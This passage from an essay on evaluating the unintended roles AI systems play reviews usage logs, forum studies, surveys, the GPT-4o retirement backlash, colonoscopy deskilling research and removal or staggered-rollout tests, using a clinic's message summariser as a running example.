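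The researchers checked the model's choices against human judgement. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a post on the blog Thoughtful Technologist, objects that they used only 149 conversations and that the human judges often disagreed. If personal messages were as rare in that set as in the main sample, it would have contained about three of them, too few to tell how well the model recognises them.

The newest figures, from 2026, don't settle the question. Zao-Sanders's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT's regular users at 900 million, up from about 700 million in the ChatGPT study, so people probably send more personal messages each day, unless the share of such messages has fallen. Neodata Group's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026) reports that the new ranking draws on nearly 13,000 cases from Reddit, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, and that therapy again came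 first. Drawing on more platforms makes the ranking less dependent on Reddit users' habits, but it still counts only what people choose to make public. Zao-Sanders's *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI* (2025) had already recommended combining such rankings with the companies' own data.

### Roles in users' own words

Forum posts are a good source of candidate roles because people who write about a chatbot often explain what it has become for them. The chatbot's own log may never record this, since someone who thinks of a chatbot as her coach may have no reason to tell it so. Forum posts are a poor basis for estimating how common each role is.

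*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extracted 8,207 accounts of interactions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities about AI companions. It grouped the metaphors in these accounts into ten roles, including soulmate, romantic partner, philosopher, coach and guardian. Support featured in 73 percent of the interactions, but other features varied by role. For example, 49 percent of interactions with "philosophers" involved exchanging knowledge, and 34 percent of those with "soulmates" involved romance.

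The researchers drew the list of roles from users' own metaphors, which allowed them to find roles they hadn't expected. They took other categories from existing theories, including six signs of behavioural addiction. They associated chatbots in the role of romantic partner with strong attachment, but more often linked coaches and guardians to disruption of users' daily lives. An evaluator who worried only about chatbot romances might have missed this disruption. The result is a reason to study "coaches" more closely, but it doesn't measure the harm they do, because the researchers inferred the signs from posts and didn't examine anybody.

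The way they chose the posts probably affected which roles they found. They searched Reddit for five phrases, such as "AI boyfriend" and "virtual partner", none of which mentioned coaching or advice. About 62 percent of the posts came from a community for Replika, a companion app. From the much larger community for Character.AI, they kept only posts with many more upvotes than downvotes, and popular posts may be more dramatic than the rest.

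The ten roles also mix planned and unplanned ones. Replika's maker sells it as a companion, so a user who calls it a soulmate is using it more or less as intended. The same word is stronger evidence of an unintended role when it comes from someone who has built a companion out of a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini, as some people in these communities had. To identify an unintended role, an evaluator has to know which product each post describes and what its maker intended it for.

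Communities that aren't about AI may give a better idea of how a general chatbot fits into people's lives. In *Like a Therapist, But Not*, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) started with 4.7 million posts from 47 Reddit communities about mental health, published between November 2022 and August 2025. They filtered these with 146 keywords and then with a language model, and removed advertisements and irrelevant posts. This left 5,126 posts by people who had used AI for emotional support or therapy, or were asking about it.

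That is about one in 700 of the posts left after the researchers removed duplicates and very short ones. Many people in these communities may have used AI this way without writing about it, so the figure doesn't measure how common the use was. The posts are more useful for showing what people valued and what went wrong. Writers tended to be more positive when the AI helped with a therapeutic task, such as reflecting on a problem, or with their goals for recovery. Feeling close to the AI was only weakly associated with a positive view. People who used AI mainly for company more often reported risks such as dependence and worsening symptoms.

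Language models labelled the posts for these and other attributes, and the labels contain a fair amount of error. Two researchers labelled the same 100 posts by hand and agreed on 74 to 95 percent of the labels, depending on the attribute. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.37 to 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.64 and 0.85 out of 1 against the labels the researchers settled on. Many writers also didn't say whether they meant to keep using AI, so their posts are weak evidence that the role lasted.

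A chatbot may also take on a role that its users don't describe. In 2023, the American National Eating Disorders Association offered a chatbot called Tessa as a supportive companion for people with eating disorders. Tessa advised some of them to restrict calories and monitor their weight, and the association took it offline. *AROMA* (Ting, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish a prescribed role, which somebody assigns, from an enacted role, which is what the supporter actually does. The association prescribed the role of companion, but Tessa acted more like a weight-loss coach.

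One study analysed 7,515 conversations from 13 data sets to identify the roles that supporters, whether people or AI systems, actually played, regardless of the roles they had been assigned. It classified each part of a conversation by how the supporter responded and what kind of help it gave, and found eight "role states", including affirming, reflecting and directing. The supporter changed state between 62 percent of consecutive turns in conversations between people, compared with 36 percent in conversations labelled as human with AI. A chatbot may therefore stay in one role when a human helper would have moved on.

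The data are a weak basis for that conclusion. One of the data sets labelled as human with AI contains replies from human counsellors to clients' messages that a model had rewritten. It accounts for 83 percent of the material with that label, so the 36 percent may largely describe human counsellors. A person got support from an AI in only 648 of the 7,515 conversations, and Ting and colleagues describe 204 of these as naturally occurring. Many of the others were role-plays or conversations between two language models.

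Even with better data, a role state would be what Craver calls an isolated description. A transcript can show that a chatbot keeps directing people, but not whether they follow its directions.

### Asking people who don't post

Surveys also reach people who never write on forums. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports an online Gallup survey, published in November 2026, of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82 percent had used AI to look something up, 68 percent had asked it for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) describes an earlier survey by the Christian youth organisation Young Life, in which more than a third of young people in 11 countries said they had an AI companion.

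According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27 percent of American adults who use the internet report making significant emotional or social use of AI.

These figures are compatible with the 1.9 percent from ChatGPT's log because they are shares of people, not messages. If every user sent 100 messages a month and two of them were personal, a survey could find that everyone used the chatbot for personal matters, while only 2 percent of the messages in the log would be personal. The groups also differ, because the ChatGPT study excluded the 15- to 17-year-olds whom Gallup included.

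An online survey is likely to miss young people who are rarely online, who may also use AI less. Respondents also had to decide what counted as a companion, and their definitions may have differed. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship highly, but only 12 percent of the Poles with one did. This could reflect different experiences, products or standards for friendship.

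Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. The researchers warn that lonely people may turn to AI, that AI may affect people's social lives, or that something else may explain both. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. About 93 percent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so for most young people AI isn't the only company available.

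### Frequent use and dependence

None of these numbers measures how much people depend on a system. A woman might ask a chatbot to correct her spelling forty times a day when her word processor's spell checker would do just as well. Her neighbour might ask it once a year whether a symptom needs a doctor, and stay at home if the answer is no. The log would contain thousands of times more messages about spelling, but worse answers could seriously harm the neighbour.

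A log that identifies accounts is better evidence of persistence, since it can show that someone has come back every evening for a year, though not what they would do if the chatbot were gone. Forum posts sometimes help with this. Agarwal and colleagues quote a user who felt anxious whenever offline and away from an AI boyfriend. But people may misjudge how they would cope, and the strength of some users' attachment to GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, became widely known only when OpenAI withdrew the model.

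A fixed list of categories can also hide a new role, even when every message is counted. Suppose people began rehearsing difficult conversations with their managers on ChatGPT. The classifying model could file these messages under role play, how-to advice, personal writing or relationships, and each category would grow a little without anyone noticing why. Clio is more likely to put the rehearsals in one cluster, if enough people hold them and the summaries mention the manager.

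### What the clinic's log would contain

Clio and the ChatGPT study both analyse messages between users and a model. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't show what people do with the answers afterwards. In the clinic, the log would contain 200 patients' messages and 200 summaries each day. Clio might group the summaries into those of symptoms and those of requests for forms. An analyst would correctly conclude that the tool summarises messages, which the vendor had already said.

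The role probably wouldn't show up in forums or surveys either. The nurses never decided to let the summaries set the order of replies, so they have little reason to write about it, and the patients don't know that the summaries exist. Nurses surveyed about what they used the tool for would mostly say that it saved them reading.

The inbox is a better place to look, if it records when each message arrived and when a nurse opened it. An evaluator could count how often nurses opened a message before an older one. If this happened with 5 percent of messages before the clinic bought the summariser and 40 percent afterwards, something changed the order in which nurses worked. The cause might be the summariser, or a new manager who told them to watch for emergencies.

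She could then compare messages that all mention chest pain but have different summaries. If patients typically waited twenty minutes when the summary included the pain and four hours when it didn't, the summaries would be a likely cause. But the model may tend to leave out symptoms that patients mention only in passing, and a nurse reading the full message might have passed over those too. To rule this out, somebody would have to change the summaries without changing the messages and see whether the order of replies changed.

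## Finding roles by changing or removing the system

If a clinic loses an ability when somebody withdraws or alters an AI system, the system was contributing to that ability. Removal tests rely on this logic, as do researchers when they ablate an attention head inside a model. The evaluator compares what the larger system can do with and without the AI, keeping everything else as similar as possible. She doesn't need to know what anybody intended, so the test works for unplanned roles as well as official ones.

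If removing an AI system from a workplace causes no loss, that result is harder to interpret than a loss would be. People may have found another way to do the system's job, just as one attention head can take over from another.

### Changing one line of the summary

Switching the summariser off completely would be a poor test of whether it influences the order of replies, because it would also slow the nurses down. Suppose they need 90 seconds to read a message with its summary and 150 seconds without. Reading 200 messages would then take eight hours and twenty minutes instead of five hours. Every patient would wait longer, including the urgent ones, even if the summaries had never influenced the order.

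The clinic could instead change only the feature that the nurses seem to use to order messages. Suppose the inbox lists the first line of each summary, and the second line appears only when a nurse opens the message. The manager picks 20 of the next 40 working days at random. On those days, the first line shows only a topic word, such as "Symptoms" or "Appointment", and the rest of the summary moves to the second line.

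| | Ordinary days | Topic-word days |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading time for each message** | 90 seconds | 90 seconds |
| **Reading time for 200 messages** | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| **Median wait for urgent messages** | 40 minutes | 95 minutes |

The change hid the signs of urgency that the ordering depends on, but left the summaries just as short, which is what saves time. Since the nurses read as fast as before, slower reading can't explain the extra 55 minutes. The evaluator can conclude that the first lines help urgent messages get early replies, separately from saving reading time. She could also try the opposite change, keeping the symptom in the first line but making the second line much longer. Reading time should then rise, while the wait for urgent messages should change much less.

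The manager has to choose the days at random because waits also depend on how busy the clinic is. If the manager had used topic words only on Mondays, when messages from the weekend pile up, the backlog alone might have caused the longer wait. The clinic gets about sixteen hazardous messages a day, so the comparison covers about 320 in each group. But messages on the same day share staff and a backlog, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 320 independent messages in each group.

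The manager could easily miss this effect in her usual figures. If the nurses answer as many messages as before at the same pace, a delay for one patient means an earlier reply for another. Suppose the *average* wait for the sixteen urgent messages also rises by 55 minutes, adding 880 minutes in total. The other 184 patients would then get their replies less than five minutes sooner on average, and the clinic's overall average wait would stay the same.

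People also compensate when a system is changed or removed. On topic-word days the nurses might open everything marked "Symptoms" first, and without that effort the wait might have exceeded 95 minutes. If the topic words became permanent, the nurses might agree to have one of them skim all new messages every hour, and the wait could fall back to 40 minutes. This would show that the clinic had found a substitute for the summaries, not that the summaries had contributed nothing. The evaluator would learn more from a weekly record of the wait than from a single figure at the end.

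### How people reacted when GPT-4o disappeared

OpenAI unintentionally carried out something like a removal test on a much larger scale. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from its release in May 2024, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to GPT-4o.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately. Some people had lost a way of working, while others felt bereaved. In one popular post, the writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring the model back and said it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on for work. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*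 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI restored it for paying users, and that Altman said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It wrote that after it had earlier removed and restored the model, "we learned more about how people actually use it day to day". Some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas to another model, and they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The company said that this feedback had shaped its newer models. OpenAI already had the records of these conversations, so its statement suggests that it hadn't learned enough from them. But OpenAI also had a reason to present an embarrassing reversal as a lesson.

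OpenAI justified the retirement partly by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, without saying which users it was counting. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the number at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, but ChatGPT already had 700 million *weekly* users in August 2025, so the true number could be several times higher. Most users also couldn't choose GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for those who paid. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it. A usage share also doesn't measure how much those people depended on the model.

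### What the protesters said they had lost

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 13 percent expressed instrumental dependency, meaning the writer had built the model into their work. One had used it as a partner in a creative business and described losing it as a blow to the business. About 27 percent expressed relational attachment. One user, who called the chatbot Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". About 6 percent of posts expressed both, and about two-thirds expressed neither.

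These figures count public posts, so they don't measure shares of GPT-4o's users, and the posts came from only 381 accounts. Results can also vary greatly with the choice of posts. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found expressions of attachment in 78 percent of the Japanese posts but only 38 percent of the English ones.

Wu's study, published in August 2026, covers a longer period and many more people. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent the model's style or the quality of its answers, 28 percent the lack of an adequate substitute, and 11 percent practical support or a history of working together. The lack of a substitute bears most directly on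 dependence, because people lose little when a system is removed if something else does the job equally well. A language model, GPT-4o mini, labeled the posts, and Wu had not finished checking the labels. In a sample of 200 posts, a human researcher agreed only moderately with a panel of models on some of the reasons.

Even with a perfect sample of users, it would be hard to tell which loss people were reacting to, because OpenAI had replaced a familiar model with an unfamiliar one and also removed the menu for choosing between models. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to refer to users' rights (28 percent against 15 percent), but Lai found no clear increase in expressions of grief among them. Some of the anger may therefore have been about how OpenAI made the change, and people might have felt it even if nobody had been fond of the old model.

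People's actions after a removal are often better evidence of dependence than their posts. By February 2026, some users were trying to build their own version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface for software developers, which takes far more effort than adding a hashtag. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), supporters were still active in October 2026, eight months after the model's retirement. One had just proposed that OpenAI publish the model's parameters so that people could run it themselves.

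But complaints alone can't show that GPT-4o had an unusual role. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that users also complained when OpenAI set a retirement date for a much later model in November 2026. Before an evaluator can say that a model had an unusual role, she needs to know how much people usually protest when a company retires a familiar model.

### Had the newer models lost their empathy?

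Many protesters said that the newer models were colder. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations about topics such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. Each script had ten user messages, and the researchers ran it five times with each of three models. An automated tool then scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy, o4-mini 8.80 and GPT-5-mini 8.83, differences small enough to be due to chance.

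Other scores did change. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

The test doesn't prove the protesters wrong. The researchers didn't test GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, the models that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. One of them founded the company that makes the scoring tool, and no human raters checked the tool's scores. The scripted user sent the same messages whatever the model said, so the test couldn't detect whether a model encouraged people to open up. A new model could also match GPT-4o's empathy in every reply without serving the same function for somebody who had spent a year getting used to GPT-4o's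 manner.

The result for the 17-year-old suggests that distress at losing a chatbot doesn't prove the chatbot was beneficial. Someone may depend on a chatbot for support and grieve when they lose it, even though it would have missed the signs of an emergency. Smokers are also distressed when they run out of cigarettes, although smoking harms them. The protests are fairly strong evidence that some people relied on GPT-4o, but finding out whether it was good for them would take a different kind of study.

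### Doctors who had grown used to AI

A removal test can also overstate what people gained from a system, because they may have changed while using it. The best-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI tools help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

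*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the tool switched on or off automatically depending on the date.

| | Examinations | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the centres had AI** | 795 | 28.4% |
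| **Afterwards, with AI off** | 648 | 22.4% |
| **Afterwards, with AI on** | 734 | 25.3% |

Doctors working with AI found no more adenomas than they had before they ever used it, and they found fewer when it was off. Taken at face value, the figures mean that the AI made up for just under half of a decline that it had itself caused, though chance could account for the difference between the AI-on figure and either of the others. An evaluator who had only the last two rows would see an ordinary removal test in which the AI seemed to help, and would miss the decline. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the tool's benefits in the same way, because the doctors in the comparison group may also have grown used to AI.

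The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent is hard to attribute to chance, but AI wasn't the only thing that changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani points out that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the analysis didn't capture, and that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The rate of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

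If the fall was real, the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost skill. Osmani suggests this, doubting that doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and give their attention to something else. In their published reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their work as hypothesis-generating.

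A later Norwegian trial didn't find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the period with AI, 26.7 percent during it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent afterwards. The rates before and after AI did not differ significantly in either group.

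Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any effect may wear off after doctors stop using the tool. The two studies also used different tools and measures, and some of the inexperienced Norwegians did very few examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak, but the Polish results are still a good reason to record how people perform before they get an AI tool.

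The Norwegian trial also suggests that a tool can have a role for some users but not others. The tool helped beginners find polyps but made no clear difference to experienced doctors. An evaluator who tested it only with them could have concluded that it did nothing.

The clinic's 55 minutes have the same limitation as the comparison between AI-on and AI-off days in Poland. They show what the first lines contribute when nurses are used to them, but not whether buying the summariser made urgent replies faster. To find that out, the manager would need waiting times from before the purchase and would have to consider what else had changed since.

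### Controlled trials

An evaluator can assign people to different systems instead of waiting for a company to withdraw one. In 2025, Fang, Liu and colleagues from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

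People in this trial were assigned to one of nine groups, unlike the #keep4o protesters, who chose to protest. Differences between the groups can therefore be attributed to the voice or the topic. Those who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. An evaluator relying on intuition might well have expected personal conversations to increase dependence.

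The trial found that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers hadn't assigned the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more. Every group also had a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether people would have been better off without one. To find that out, researchers could recruit regular users, pay a random half of them to stop for two weeks, and record what they did instead. Those records would show when people found a substitute, such as calling a friend, and when they went without, such as getting no advice about a symptom.

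### Staggered release and substitution

Companies rarely want to withhold a product from half their customers for long, but they can often introduce it in stages. Suppose a health service gives the summariser to one clinic each month, in random order, until all six of its clinics have it. At the end of the third month, three clinics have it and three don't. A flu outbreak would affect all six, so comparing the two groups in the same month largely removes the effect of the flu. The service can also compare each clinic's results before and after it received the summariser.

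In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a gradual introduction of this kind, though not a random one, among 5,172 customer-support agents at one company. Access to an AI assistant raised issues resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. The assistant's occasional outages served as small removal tests. During them, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. They seem to have learned from the assistant, which is the opposite of what the Polish study suggested about endoscopists.

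Developers can stagger a withdrawal too. OpenAI could have removed GPT-4o from a random tenth of its users a few weeks before the rest and compared how the two groups worked and felt. This would have given researchers the comparison group they lacked. Naito recommends gradual rollouts and short periods in which the old and new models are both available, mainly to soften the backlash, but nobody tested this recommendation on GPT-4o.

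The evaluator has to stagger the change across units that don't affect each other. If only half the clinic's nurses saw topic words, the nurses who still saw full first lines would pick out the urgent messages, and the wait might hardly change. So the manager switched all the nurses together, a whole day at a time. At the German petrol stations, margins rose only if both competitors used pricing software, so the unit would have to be a whole local market.

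Replacing the system can show which of its features matter. The clinic could display the first ten words of each patient's message instead of the summary's first line. If urgent messages still got a reply within 40 minutes, the nurses would need only a glimpse of the content, which a much simpler tool could provide. If the wait rose, the clinic could try another vendor's summariser. If the wait then returned to 40 minutes, that would suggest that any decent summary can fill the role, not just this product's.

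### When removal could do harm

In the clinic, topic words would leave some people with chest pain waiting nearly an hour longer, and no responsible manager would agree to that just to learn what the software does. Withdrawing a chatbot can hurt people too. The psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some GPT-4o users might grieve for it as they would for a friend.

A safer option is to make a change that should help. On randomly chosen days, the clinic could put any warning symptom in capital letters at the start of the first line. If urgent patients then got faster replies, the first line must influence the order of replies. If nothing changed, the nurses might already have been noticing every symptom, so this version is more likely to miss a real role.

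The nurses could also sort a copy of last month's inbox, in which every message already has a reply, so no patient would have to wait. Half the nurses would see topic words and half would see the usual first lines, and the evaluator would record the order in which they opened the messages. However, a nurse in a quiet room may read more carefully than she does at work.

If the evaluator needs results from a real working day, she can have an extra nurse on topic-word days who reads each message as it arrives and calls anyone who might be in danger. Each message would stay in the inbox, so the evaluator could still record when the other nurses opened it. Ideally, she would not tell them which days have the extra nurse, because they might take less care if they knew someone else was watching for emergencies.
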